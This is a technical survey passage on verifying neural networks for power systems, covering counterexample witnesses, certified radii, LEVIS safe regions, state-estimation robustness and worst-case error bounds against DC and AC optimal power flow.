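A large difference is not always the network's mistake, because the power-flow equations can have several solutions for the same inputs. *Numerical Polynomial Homotopy Continuation Method to Locate All The Power Flow Solutions* (Mehta, Nguyen and Turitsyn, 2014) gives a two-bus example in which the voltage at the load bus is 0.985 per unit in one solution and about 0.02 in the other. *Investigating Continuous Power Flow Solutions of IEEE-14 Bus System* (2018) cites 30 separate solutions for the 14-bus grid and adds at least two continuous families of solutions. Real grids typically operate at the solution with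 the highest voltages, but all the solutions satisfy the equations that Parker used as constraints.

Parker therefore also measured how far the network's own predictions were from balancing power at each bus. A prediction that matched a different valid solution would balance almost perfectly. The imbalance score averaged 0.3 for the witnesses, compared with 0.04 for the training data, and no witness scored below 0.1, so the witness predictions were inaccurate for every valid solution. The size of an individual error may still be misleading if the grid would settle at a different solution from the one used to calculate it. An engineer can check this by solving the power flow again from normal operating voltages.

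### Load shedding caused by a line-switching network

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) obtained a guaranteed bound from a local search. Their networks choose which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk while supplying as much load as possible. An exact calculation takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The abstract mentions networks with more than 10 million parameters, although the largest of the 12 networks listed has 9.64 million.

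The harm from a bad switching decision depends on how well the control room responds, so Chevalier and colleagues treat the problem as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

worst load shed = max over network inputs ( min over generator settings ( load shed ) )

The attacker chooses the fire risk of the lines, the weight placed on that risk, and the loads, each within 25% of its normal value. The neural network then switches the lines, and the defender adjusts the generators to cut off as little load as possible.

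To make this solvable, Chevalier and colleagues relax the AC equations in the defender's problem. The relaxation gives the defender options that the real grid lacks, so it can only underestimate the load shed. They then replace the defender's minimisation with its dual, a maximisation problem whose every permitted solution gives a value no higher than the minimum. Attacker and defender are now both maximising, so the two problems merge into one, which IPOPT solves locally. The result satisfies

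value found ≤ load shed with relaxed physics ≤ actual load shed for these inputs ≤ worst load shed

If IPOPT stops at a lower peak, the bound is weaker but still valid.

This bound applies to a grid whose lines can be partly on, because IPOPT needs smooth outputs. In service, the operator would round each line to on or off, so Chevalier and colleagues did the same for the inputs they had found and recalculated the load shed. They compared the results with the worst of 100 random inputs for each network. The table shows the ratio of the load shed found by optimisation to that found by random sampling, across four network sizes per grid.

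| Grid | Lines partly on | Lines rounded to on or off |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 1.1 to 3.5 times | 1.1 to 1.6 times |
| 24 buses | 4.9 to 12.1 times | 2.6 to 3.6 times |
| 118 buses | 1.8 to 2.7 times | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

The optimisation found more load shedding than random sampling in every case, in roughly 1 to 30 seconds, but 100 samples make a weak comparison. On the 118-bus grid, some random inputs made the largest networks switch off so many lines that the generator calculation failed. Chevalier and colleagues replaced those inputs with new ones, though they may have been among the worst. The true worst case could also be higher than anything the optimisation found, because the method gives no upper bound. Getting one would require relaxing the network as well.

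### Checking a witness

The engineer should run the deployed model on the witness, including any steps that scale its inputs or limit its outputs. Solvers allow small numerical errors, which can matter when the limits on a ReLU are loose. Suppose a solver accepts 0.00001 as zero for the binary variable δ, and the ReLU's upper limit u is 10,000. The constraint h ≤ u·δ then allows an output of up to 0.1 from a ReLU that should output zero. With an output weight of 10, the solver's forecast can be 1 MW higher than the real network's.

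Ladner and colleagues recompute the output of every witness (an input offered as evidence that a property is false) in a fixed version of standard software. Under the 2026 competition rules, the input must lie exactly within the input set, because any tolerance there would enlarge the set and could make a true property false. A tool still earns full points if its witness's output misses the threshold by up to 0.0001, but that witness can't overturn another tool's proof. Even the recomputed output contains rounding errors, so a witness whose output is this close to the threshold is weak evidence that a forecaster fails.

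An operator can judge the witness more easily in physical units. In the two-input example, the witness (1, −1) means a temperature 10 °C above normal and a recent load of 80 MW. Rounding each value to its sensor's precision and running the model again is also useful. If the violation disappears, it depended on a difference the sensor could not record.

The engineer then checks whether such conditions could occur. On the 14-bus grid, the worst case that Chevalier and colleagues found for their largest neural network raised active power at most loads to the upper limit and lowered reactive power to the lower limit. For example, a load of 100 MW and 30 Mvar would become 125 MW and 22.5 Mvar. They suggest that the lower reactive demand probably led the network to switch off more lines. But active and reactive demand usually rise together when customers switch on more of the same equipment, so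 a planner might consider this combination unrealistic. If it is impossible, the engineer can exclude it with a constraint and search again.

Nearby training data can help explain the extreme output. If no training inputs are close to the witness, the network is extrapolating. If several are close and their recorded outputs are ordinary, the network has learned that region badly. If the recorded outputs are also extreme, the forecast may be correct. Many of Parker's witnesses had generator voltages close to the lower limit of 0.94 per unit, and Parker suggests adding training examples near that limit.

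### Several inputs with the same extreme forecast

A solver usually returns only one input that gives the maximum forecast, even if many do. In the two-input example, the forecast is 120 MW whenever x1 = 1, whatever the value of x2. Both (1, 1), with a high recent load, and (1, −1), with a low one, give this forecast. An engineer who sees only (1, 1) might wrongly conclude that hot weather and a high recent load together cause the highest forecast.

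To find which inputs matter, the engineer can add y ≥ 120 as a constraint and solve for the smallest and largest value of each input. Here x1 must be 1, while x2 can be anything from −1 to 1, so only the temperature matters at the maximum. With a threshold of 119 MW, x1 can fall to 0.9, but only if x2 is 1 or −1. At x2 = 0, it must be at least 0.95. Separate ranges for x1 and x2 would not show this dependence, so it helps to fix one input at several values and solve for the range of the other.

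For networks too large for an exact solver, gradient ascent from many starting points can roughly identify the inputs that give the highest forecast. In the example, searches that start where both ReLUs are on raise x1 to 1 and leave x2 unchanged, so they end at different points along the same edge. This spread shows that x2 can vary while the forecast stays at its maximum. Even if all the searches ended close together, inputs elsewhere could give an equally high forecast.

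## Measuring the region where predictions stay acceptable

A witness shows that some input produces an extreme forecast. An operator who has just received an ordinary forecast wants to know how far off its inputs can be before the forecast becomes unacceptable. Engineers measure this distance in three ways that are easy to confuse.

### Three measures

The certified radius applies only to one input x0 and one acceptable range [a, b]. It is a proved lower bound on r, the largest distance from x0 within which every output stays acceptable.

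The smallest perturbation also belongs to one input, but here the engineer fixes an output error β and looks for the nearest input that causes it:

δ(x0) = min ‖x − x0‖∞ subject to |f(x) − y_ref| ≥ β

The reference y_ref is the value the output should have. If y_ref is the network's own forecast f(x0), and the acceptable range is f(x0) ± β, then δ and r are the same number. They differ if y_ref is the true value, because the network's error at x0 then uses up part of the tolerance. At the input (0, 0), the two-input example forecasts 100 MW, and a change of up to d in each input can raise this to 100 + 20·d MW. With β = 5 MW, δ is 0.25 if the true load is 100 MW. If the true load is 98 MW, the forecast reaches the upper limit at 103 MW, so δ falls to 0.15.

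The largest change has no reference input. The engineer fixes the size ε of the input change and searches the whole input set for the place where it matters most:

C(ε) = max |f(x + e) − f(x)| over all x and x + e in X with |e_i| ≤ ε

If C(ε) is at most β, every input in X has a radius of at least ε for a tolerance of ±β around its own forecast. In the example, C(ε) is 20·ε, so changing an input by up to 0.25 never moves its forecast by more than 5 MW. Many inputs have a larger radius for that tolerance. The radius at (−0.5, 0.2) is 0.4, because the forecast is flat there.

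| Measure | Fixed in advance | Result | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | An input and an acceptable range | An input distance proved safe | The neighbourhood of that input |
| Smallest perturbation | An input and an output error | The distance to the nearest input that causes the error | The neighbourhood of that input |
| Largest change | The size of an input change | The largest resulting change in the output | The whole input set |

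### Finding the radius by bisection

Tekeler and colleagues state the standard verification problem as a check on a ball, which is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of x0. The verifier computes the worst output in the ball, or a bound on it, and compares that with a limit. Repeating the check for balls of different sizes gives the radius of the region where predictions stay acceptable.

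1. Run the network on x0 to confirm that its output is acceptable. Start with a bracket from 0 to the distance of a known violation, or to the edge of the input set if no violation is known.
2. Take the midpoint r. Ask the verifier whether any input within r of x0 gives an output above b, and whether any gives an output below a.
3. If the verifier proves that neither can happen, raise the lower end of the bracket to r.
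4. If it finds a witness, lower the upper end to the witness's distance from x0, which may be less than r.
5. If it cannot decide, try a smaller r, but do not record the larger one as unsafe.
6. Stop when the bracket is narrow enough, and report its lower end as the certified radius.

The procedure works because each ball contains all smaller balls around the same input, so a proof for one distance covers every shorter distance.

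Giraud and colleagues found that the certified worst-case violations of their optimal-power-flow networks fell steadily as they shrank the input domain. For the networks that predict generator power directly, nearly all the violations dropped almost to zero. The active-power violation on the 300-bus grid fell the least, to 5% of its full-domain value.

The two-input example uses x0 = (0, 0) and a tolerance of ±5 MW, so the acceptable range is 95 to 105 MW. The forecast never falls below 100 MW, so only the upper limit matters. The table gives the highest forecast according to each method.

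| Distance r | Intervals (100 + 40·r) | Linear relaxation (100 + 30·r) | Exact (100 + 20·r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 MW | 115 MW | 110 MW |
| 0.25 | 110 MW | 107.5 MW | 105 MW |
| 0.167 | 106.7 MW | 105 MW | 103.3 MW |
| 0.125 | 105 MW | 103.75 MW | 102.5 MW |

The certified radius is therefore 0.125 by intervals, 0.167 by linear relaxation and 0.25 by an exact method. In physical units, intervals certify temperature errors up to 1.25 °C together with load errors up to 2.5 MW. The exact method certifies errors up to 2.5 °C and 5 MW for the same network and tolerance.

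An exact solver can skip the bisection and minimise the distance directly, once with the constraint f(x) ≥ b and once with f(x) ≤ a. If it runs out of time, its proved lower bound on the distance is still a valid certified radius.

A single distance for all features has the same drawback as ε, described earlier, because it gives each feature the same fraction of its range. The engineer can instead multiply each input's expected error by a common factor k and find the largest k for which the forecast stays acceptable. With expected errors of 2 °C and 2 MW, or 0.2 and 0.1 in scaled units, the highest forecast around (0, 0) is 100 + 4·k, so the largest acceptable k is 1.25. The forecast therefore stays acceptable as long as the input errors are at most 25% larger than expected, which an operator can interpret more easily than a radius of 0.25.

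### When the acceptable region is lopsided

The nearest violation determines the radius, however far away the violations in other directions are. In the example, slightly warmer weather pushes the forecast above 105 MW, but colder weather never does. The forecast is acceptable over an area of 1.9375 out of the domain's total area of 4. The square of radius 0.25 around (0, 0) has an area of 0.25, which is about 13% of the acceptable set.

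A box with a separate limit on each side can cover more inputs than the square. Starting from the square, the engineer can push one side outwards at a time and verify the larger box after each step. The left side can move all the way to x1 = −1, but the other three cannot move because each already touches an input that gives 105 MW. The resulting box runs from −1 to 0.25 in x1 and from −0.25 to 0.25 in x2. Its area is 0.625, two and a half times that of the square. Predictions are therefore certified as acceptable for every temperature from 10 °C below normal to 2.5 °C above, with a recent load between 95 and 105 MW. The last step needs an exact method because linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 108.6 MW on the box, which is too loose to prove this.

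The safe box with the largest area may not be the most useful. The box from −1 to 0 in x1 and from −0.5 to 0.5 in x2 is also safe and has an area of 1.0, but (0, 0) lies on its right-hand edge, so it allows no temperature above normal. An engineer who wants protection around today's forecast should first set the minimum margin on each side and then maximise the area.

### Large verified balls

*LEVIS* automates the search for large safe regions. Its basic step is to calculate exactly the nearest violation to a given centre, which gives the largest safe ball around that centre. Two algorithms choose the centres.

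LEVIS-α looks for one large ball by moving the centre away from nearby violations:

1. Find the nearest violation to the current centre.
2. Find the first violation in the opposite direction, and then pairs of violations on opposite sides along directions perpendicular to this one.
3. Move the centre to the average of all these points.
4. Repeat until the radius stops changing.

In the two-input example, the edge of the domain has to count as a violation because the method requires a bounded region. From (0, 0), the violations lie at (0.25, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and the edge is at (−1, 0). The average of these four points is (−0.1875, 0).

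| Step | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (−0.188, 0) | 0.344 |
| 2 | (−0.422, 0) | 0.461 |
| 3 | (−0.480, 0) | 0.490 |
| Limit | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The radius doubles and the area grows from 0.25 to 1.0. The limit is the box described above that has (0, 0) on its edge, so LEVIS-α finds the largest safe square here but leaves no margin on the warm side of the original input.

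The convergence proof in *LEVIS* assumes that the acceptable region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region in the example is convex, but a deep network's region often will not be. If a narrow passage joins two wide parts of the region, the ball's centre may jump back and forth between them. *LEVIS* conjectures that this is rare. Each ball is still safe, so an engineer can stop at any step and keep the best one.

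LEVIS-β collects many balls to cover a region of irregular shape. It stores the ball around the first centre, picks a direction, and finds the first violation along it. The next centre lies on that line, at 99% of the ball's radius. If a stored ball contains this point, the algorithm moves the point halfway towards the violation, and repeats this until the point is outside all stored balls or almost at the violation. Every point between the old centre and the first violation gives an acceptable output, so the new centre always does too. If a ball is tiny, the algorithm draws a new centre at random, which lets it reach parts of the acceptable region that are separate from the first one.

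#### The 9-bus test

The power-system test in *LEVIS* used a network with fewer than 100 neurons that predicts DC optimal power flow on a 9-bus grid. The network's inputs are three loads with normal values of 125, 90 and 100 MW, and its outputs are the powers of three generators. An output is acceptable if every generator stays within its limits, which are 30 to 100 MW for the first generator, for example.

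The test compared the exact radius around the normal loads with a quick lower bound based on a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid K. In the two-input example, K = 2 × 20 = 40, so the lower bound on the radius is 5/40 = 0.125, the same value that interval bounds give.

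| How the changes in the three loads combine | Lipschitz bound | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change (∞-norm, a cube) | 4.52 MW | 16.24 MW |
| Sum of the changes (1-norm, an octahedron) | 4.80 MW | 47.28 MW |
| Root of the summed squares (2-norm, a sphere) | 12.88 MW | 28.12 MW |

The exact radii are about 2 to 10 times as large as the quick ones. If all three loads change by 16.24 MW at once, the changes add up to 48.7 MW and the root of their summed squares is 28.1 MW, close to the values in the table. This suggests that the nearest violation occurs when a change in total demand causes the network to break a generator limit, which makes sense on an uncongested grid.

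*LEVIS* states that the cube has the largest volume of the three shapes and chooses it partly because cubes fit together with few gaps. The radii in the table give the opposite order: about 34,000 cubic megawatts for the cube, 93,000 for the sphere and 141,000 for the octahedron. The statement refers to a drawing that may show a different trained network. Either way, the best shape depends on the predictor. In the two-input example, the nearest violation lies along the temperature axis, so all three norms give the same radius, 0.25, and the square is the largest shape.

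LEVIS-α, which moves the centre, found radii 3 to 9 times as large as those from the two methods that keep it fixed. LEVIS-β found 52 cubes, with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 MW. The mean radius was 3.75 MW but the median was only 0.42 MW, because most of the cubes were small and near the boundary of the acceptable region. The largest cube has about 177,000 times the volume of a cube with the median radius. Nearly all the coverage therefore comes from a few large cubes, and an engineer short of time could stop after finding those.

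The certificate guarantees only that the predicted generator powers stay within their limits throughout the cube of radius 16.24 MW. The training loads varied by 10%, or 9 to 12.5 MW, so the cube extends beyond the training data for every load, and the predictions may be inaccurate. They also may not add up to the demand, because the specification leaves out the power balance.

For larger networks, *LEVIS* replaces the exact solver with a faster hybrid. A local solver first finds a nearby violation, and a small exact program then determines the on/off states of only those ReLUs whose input is zero at that point. On image classifiers with 894 neurons, the hybrid was about 8 times as fast as an exact solver on one data set and 3 times as fast on another, and the distances found by the two methods differed by at most 0.004. The hybrid is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if the other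 ReLUs keep their on/off states. If they don't, a closer violation may exist, and the ball would then contain unsafe inputs. The 9-bus results came from the exact solver, so they do not have this weakness.

### Voltage estimates on a distribution feeder

Azimian and colleagues applied two of these ideas to their voltage estimator for a modified 34-node feeder. The network has two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and its three sensors, at nodes 800, 850 and 832, measure voltage and current.

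Their first formulation, which they call robustness, fixes the sensor error and computes the largest error in each estimated voltage. For voltage i, with true value y_i and sensor limits α_j, it is

E_i = max( |max (f_i(x) − y_i)|, |min (f_i(x) − y_i)| ) subject to |x_j − x0_j| ≤ α_j

The sensor limits were 0.05% in magnitude and 0.025° in angle. The resulting errors exceeded the test-set maximum at every node shown. The errors fell when Azimian and colleagues increased the number of samples from 7,500 to 10,000, and fell by less when they increased it to 12,500.

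The second formulation, trustworthiness, is the smallest perturbation δ when the true voltage is the reference and β is 1%. The results cover the 30 nodes that have a phase A.

| Number of nodes | Smallest measurement error that causes a 1% voltage error |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.82% to 0.97% |
| 6 | 3.5% to 10.6% |
| 10 | None found |

Every value found is far above the sensor limit. At the 14 most sensitive nodes, a measurement error of just under 1% produces a voltage error of 1%, so the network amplifies sensor errors only slightly.

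A large δ can also be a drawback. Nodes 800 and 850 have sensors, yet Azimian and colleagues found no measurement error that could put the estimates there wrong by 1%. The network has probably learned that these voltages hardly vary and gives the readings little weight. The estimator for a large real feeder, with a single sensor at its head, was similarly insensitive. Even with a stricter β of 0.2%, no measurement error could push the estimate out of bounds at 527 of 642 nodes, and the other 115 required an error of at least 5.4%. An estimator this insensitive is well protected against a faulty sensor, but it might also miss a real voltage drop of a few per cent, which would change the readings in the same way as a sensor error.

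Like Venzke and colleagues, Azimian and colleagues saved time by fixing ReLUs that never switched during training. This shortcut matters more for δ than for E_i. Sensor errors of 0.05% are unlikely to make a fixed ReLU switch, but errors of 5 or 10% may well. The solver could then miss the closest violation and report an unsafely large δ.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, kept the network small enough for exact methods. Without it, Azimian and colleagues needed eight layers of 500 neurons for similar accuracy, a total of 4,000 ReLUs instead of 60. Rescaling with fixed coefficients is linear, so it adds no binary variables.

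### The largest change anywhere

Both state-estimation measures must start from a known operating condition. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) instead computes C(ε), the largest change in output that a small perturbation can cause at any input. Its optimisation program contains two copies of the network, with inputs x and x + e, and maximises the difference between their outputs. For a network with P hidden neurons, the program needs P binary variables per copy and one for the sign of the difference, or 141 in total for 70 neurons.

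The networks have one hidden layer, and each neuron has a gate that depends on a vector s_i, which is chosen before training, often at random. If s_i·x is at least zero for an input x, the gate is open and the neuron adds u_i·x to the output, where u_i holds the trained weights. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Because the gates are fixed, finding the best weights is a convex problem, so the solver reaches the lowest training error possible with those gates from any starting point. Pallage and Lesage-Landry also train for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. This adds a penalty on large weights, which they expected to make the predictor more stable.

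They tested the accuracy of these networks on the hourly electricity use of 16 non-residential buildings in Montréal. The inputs were the hour, the day of the week, a flag for weekends and holidays, and the temperature, sunshine and wind. Each model was trained on 12 weeks of data and predicted the following week. The network had a lower mean absolute error than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, on 10 of the 16 buildings. One version included the constraint that consumption cannot be negative. The table shows how many test forecasts were negative anyway.

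| Method | Negative forecasts |
|---|---|
| Network trained with the constraint | 1,431 |
| Network trained without it | 2,277 |
| Gaussian process | 2,404 |
| Linear regression with the same robust training | 3,495 |
| Support vector regression | 4,625 |

The constraint removed 37% of the network's negative forecasts but left 1,431, because training enforces it only at the recorded inputs. To rule out negative forecasts for all inputs in a set, the engineer has to compute the network's minimum output over that set after training.

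Pallage and Lesage-Landry computed C(ε) for networks trained on two public benchmark sets, one on concrete strength and one on the energy efficiency of building designs. The second set is separate from the Montréal data and contains no hourly consumption. Pallage's 2025 master's thesis, *Contributions to the Trustworthy Machine Learning Pipeline*, which also applies the bound to control, likewise describes the stability tests as using machine-learning benchmark sets. The stability of the Montréal forecasters therefore remains unknown.

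On the benchmark sets, a stronger penalty generally made the networks more stable, but networks with many neurons and a weak penalty had the lowest test errors. On the energy-efficiency set, C(ε) reached the millions when the penalty was weak. An engineer who chose a model by test error alone could therefore end up with a very unstable one. Some networks with many neurons and a medium penalty were both accurate and stable.

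The network's gated form may partly explain the extreme values. In an ordinary ReLU network, a neuron's output is zero when it switches on, so the forecast has no jumps. Here, the gate depends on s_i and the contribution on u_i, so a neuron's output can jump from zero to a large value when it switches on. Pallage and Lesage-Landry ran the stability tests on this gated form without converting it to an ordinary network. Computing C(ε) for ever smaller ε would show whether jumps are responsible, because C(ε) shrinks to zero unless the network has jumps, in which case it never falls below the size of the largest one.

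## Bounding the error against a physical model

A predictor can have a narrow output range and large certified radii and still be wrong. Suppose the true load in the two-input example follows another invented formula, in which only warm weather matters:

g(x) = 100 + 20·max(x1, 0)

Over the full square of inputs, the prediction and the true load both range from 100 to 120 MW. At (0, 1) and (0, −1), however, the prediction is 110 MW and the true load is 100 MW, so it is 10 MW too high. The two output ranges show only that the error lies between −20 and 20 MW.

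To find the worst-case error, the verifier has to evaluate both functions at the same input:

E = max |f(x) − g(x)| over all x in X

In the example, max(x1, 0) is itself a ReLU, so the difference is a network with three ReLUs:

f(x) − g(x) = 10·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 10·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 20·ReLU(x1)

The error is 10·(|x2| − |x1|) where |x2| is larger than |x1|, and zero elsewhere. The forecast is therefore never too low and at most 10 MW too high. Linear relaxation with the best slopes proves only that the error lies between −10 and 20 MW, because the reference formula has to be relaxed too. Splitting the square at x1 = 0, where the formula bends, and recomputing the limits on the other two ReLUs lowers the upper bound to 13.3 MW.

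### How the physics enters the optimisation

Physics often gives equations instead of a formula for the answer. If the correct output y satisfies h(x, y) = 0, the solver can treat y as an extra variable:

maximise |f(x) − y| subject to h(x, y) = 0 and x in X

It then chooses the input and the correct output together. Parker's local search on the 14-bus grid had this form, but it gave no upper bound. If the correct output is the solution of an optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest generation schedule, the conditions that identify an optimum replace h.

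A simpler approach is to insert the prediction into the equations and maximise the residual |h(x, f(x))|, the amount by which they fail to hold. The solver then doesn't need the correct answer. However, the residual can be small even when the prediction error is large. On a line without losses and with fixed voltages, the power is proportional to the sine of the angle between the voltages at its ends. If the true angle is 0° and a network predicts 10°, the power is wrong by 17.4% of the line's maximum. If the true angle is 80° and the network predicts 90°, the same 10° error makes the power wrong by only 1.5% of the maximum.

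Training a network to reduce a residual does not bound the residual either. Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025), in *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, trained a network to model the plasma in a fusion reactor by penalising the equation's residual at sampled points. Their verification queries set limits on the inputs and the predicted magnetic flux, so they do not bound the residual between the sampled points.

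### Why future demand has no such reference

The voltages at every bus determine the power flows in a grid, so every input to a neural network that predicts flows from voltages has a correct output. But no known equation gives tomorrow's demand. Two days with the same weather forecast, calendar and recent load can have different demand, so no function of those inputs could be right on both.

An engineer can still compare a load forecaster with a reference model g, such as a thermal model of a building. The error then splits into two parts:

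|f(x) − actual load| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − actual load|

Verification bounds the network's deviation from the physical model for every input in X, but the physical model's own error can only be estimated from past data. If the network is proven to stay within 2% of a building model that is wrong by 8% on some days, the forecast may be wrong by up to 10% on those days.

Grid equations are themselves a model of the real grid. They depend on assumed line data and on which lines are in service, and the DC equations leave out voltage changes and losses. A neural network that matches a DC reference perfectly still has all the errors of the DC approximation.

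### Worst cases against optimal power flow

Venzke and colleagues computed three guarantees for networks that take the load at each bus and predict the cheapest generation schedule under the DC equations:

- the largest violation of a generator or line limit, in megawatts
- the largest distance between a generator's predicted and optimal output, as a percentage of that generator's range
- the largest sub-optimality, meaning the extra cost of the predicted schedule, as a percentage of the cost at full load

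Computing the violation does not require an optimal schedule. Line flows in the DC model are linear in generation and load, so the MILP can include them directly.

Distance and sub-optimality need the optimal schedule for whatever loads the solver tries. Venzke and colleagues describe that schedule by its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at an optimum of a linear program and nowhere else. Suppose one generator produces up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and another covers the rest at $50. For a demand of 130 MW, the optimum is 100 and 30 MW. One more megawatt of cheap capacity would save $30 an hour, so the cheap generator's upper limit has a multiplier μ of 30. The KKT conditions require

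μ·(p_max − p) = 0

so a limit with a non-zero multiplier must be reached. A schedule of 90 and 40 MW fails this test because the cheap generator has 10 MW to spare.

The condition multiplies two unknowns, which a MILP does not allow. A binary variable r and a large constant M replace it:

p_max − p ≤ M·r and μ ≤ M·(1 − r)

If r is 0, the generator is at its limit, and if r is 1, the multiplier is zero. Venzke and colleagues set M to 100,000 and checked afterwards that it had not restricted the solution. Every upper and lower limit needs its own r, which adds up to 410 binary variables on the 118-bus grid and 936 on the 300-bus grid, while the neural network has only 150 ReLUs.

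Each load could vary independently from 60% to 100% of its maximum. Venzke and colleagues did not go higher because the optimal power-flow problem often has no solution above that range. They drew 100,000 load patterns per grid, trained on 80% of them, and repeated the training five times. The table compares the worst case among all these samples with the exact worst case, averaged over the five networks.

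| Grid | Generator-limit violation, sampled / exact | Distance, sampled / exact | Sub-optimality, sampled / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 / 2.8 MW | 1.2% / 1.4% | 3.3% / 3.8% |
| 30 buses | 1.7 / 3.6 MW | 2.0% / 6.4% | 0.6% / 2.5% |
| 39 buses | 51.9 / 270.6 MW | 6.2% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 3.1% |
| 57 buses | 4.2 / 23.7 MW | 0.5% / 18.6% | 0.2% / 1.8% |
| 118 buses | 149.4 / 997.8 MW | 35.0% / 265.7% | 0.2% / 1.6% |
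| 162 buses | 228.0 / 1,563.3 MW | not solved | not solved |
| 300 buses | 474.5 / 3,658.5 MW | not solved | not solved |

Venzke and colleagues summarise the gap between the exact and sampled worst cases as tenfold, which is closer to the averages than to the extremes. The exact worst case was on average 6.7 times the sampled one for violations and 8.5 times for distance and sub-optimality, but the highest single ratios were 32.7 and 37.9. The networks' mean absolute error was at most 0.9% of the generators' ranges, which is good by ordinary standards, yet the worst generator violation on the 300-bus grid was about 16% of the maximum total load. More reassuringly, no permitted load pattern on the 57-bus grid could make the predicted schedule overload a line.

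The low sub-optimality figures mean little on their own, because a schedule that breaks limits can be cheaper than the true optimum, which makes the cost measure negative. An optimal schedule respects every limit, so a distance of 265.7% means the prediction was outside the generator's limits by at least 165.7% of its range. An engineer should therefore check the violations before the cost.

The distance can also overstate the error when two schedules share the lowest cost. Both satisfy the KKT conditions, so the solver will compare the prediction with the one farther away. Venzke and colleagues assume the optimum is unique, which they note is almost always true.

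Much of the error collects at the slack generator, whose output the network does not predict. This generator makes up the difference between demand and the other generators' output, so it absorbs all their errors. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of 35 runs, and in 24 of 35 the worst overload was on a line connected directly to its bus. Sharing the imbalance among several generators might reduce both the violations and the overloads.

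Venzke and colleagues narrowed the load range from 60–100% to 68–92%, which cut off the edges where the worst cases lie. All the worst-case values on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids then fell to less than a fifth of their original size. An operator can therefore train a network on a wider load range than it will be used on, before trying methods that reduce violations during training.

The violation programs took 1.4 minutes per grid on a laptop, after 3.4 minutes spent tightening the ReLU limits. The programs with KKT conditions took 0.3 minutes on the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid. They did not finish within three hours on the two largest grids.

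### Upper bounds against the AC equations

The AC equations are harder because they multiply unknowns. The power on a lossless line with reactance R is

P = V1·V2·sin(θ1 − θ2) / R

where V and θ are the size and angle of the voltage at each end. Writing each voltage as a horizontal part a = V·cos θ and a vertical part b = V·sin θ removes the sine:

P = (b1·a2 − a1·b2) / R

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* expresses every quantity of interest as a sum of products of two inputs. The networks predict the squared voltage and the power entering the grid at each bus, and the squared current at both ends of each line. Each network adds the output of one hidden layer of 25 to 100 ReLUs to a linear approximation of the physics, so the ReLUs learn only a correction.

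To find the largest difference between the equations and the neural network, a solver must handle both these products and the on/off choices of the ReLUs. Earlier researchers tried to compute the worst line overload for a neural network for AC optimal power flow on a 39-bus grid, but their solver could not finish within five hours. *Global Performance Guarantees* therefore uses a semidefinite relaxation to compute a proven upper bound on the error instead of the exact maximum.

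For example, with one input x between −1 and 1, the relaxation replaces x² with a new variable S and requires only that S ≥ x². S then has no upper limit, so the relaxation alone gives no upper bound on x². But 1 − x and 1 + x are both at least zero, so their product, 1 − x², is too. Replacing x² with S in this product gives the extra constraint S ≤ 1, and 1 is the true maximum of x². Constraints made this way are called Sherali–Adams cuts. With many inputs, the new variables form a matrix with an entry for every product of two variables, and the condition S ≥ x² becomes the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues).

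Multiplying the 398 constraints of the 14-bus problem by one another produces 158,404 cuts, too many for the solver. The method, Sequential Targeted Tightening, therefore starts with a few cuts, solves the problem, adds the cuts that the solution violates most, and repeats. In one example, adding 32 cuts over four rounds also fixed violations of about 2,500 others. Every round gives a valid upper bound that is no higher than the previous one, so the engineer can stop after any round.

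In the tests, each load could vary by 50% either way, and each problem was run for ten rounds. Gurobi was then run on the original problem for the same amount of time. The table shows how many times higher Gurobi's upper bound on the error in active power was at the five best-connected buses of each grid.

| Grid | ReLUs | Mean ratio | Lowest and highest ratio | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 25 | 37.8 | 8.6 and 89.2 | 16 s |
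| 57 buses | 50 | 46.3 | 3.2 and 107.3 | 128 s |
| 118 buses | 75 | 7.7 | 1.5 and 18.3 | 319 s |
| 200 buses | 100 | 3,041 | 30.7 and 5,007.5 | 2,007 s |

A ratio of 3,041 shows mainly that Gurobi's bound was extremely loose after half an hour. It doesn't show how close the new bound was to the true worst-case error, which nobody computed for these problems. For the squared voltage at one bus of the 57-bus grid, Gurobi did find the exact worst-case error, almost 100 times faster than the relaxation found a bound within 5% of it. This problem is easier because a squared voltage is a sum of two squares, and these are subtracted when looking for the largest overestimate, which makes the problem convex apart from the ReLUs.

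The guarantee covers only inputs for which the network's own outputs stay within the operating limits. This suits a network used inside an optimiser, because the optimiser discards any point where the network predicts a violation. The guarantee does not cover points where the real grid could operate safely but the network predicts a violation.

Larger grids would need a different relaxation. The biggest matrix in the tests was 599 by 599, and *Global Performance Guarantees* describes much larger ones as prohibitive. Tightening the ReLU limits took almost five hours, far longer than the verification. The semidefinite solver was numerically sensitive and ran with loosened tolerances, so a strict proof would need a separate check of its result.

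### Many limits in one check

A grid can have thousands of limits, and a separate verification for each would be slow. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* merges them by adding layers to the network that compute the smallest remaining margin. The layers rely on the identity

min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q)

Suppose four generators are 5, 2, 7 and 4 MW below their limits. One added layer takes the smaller margin in each pair, giving 2 and 4 MW, and a second layer takes the smaller of those, 2 MW. If the verifier proves that this final number is never negative, no generator can exceed its limit. Merging n limits this way takes n − 1 extra ReLUs and is exact.

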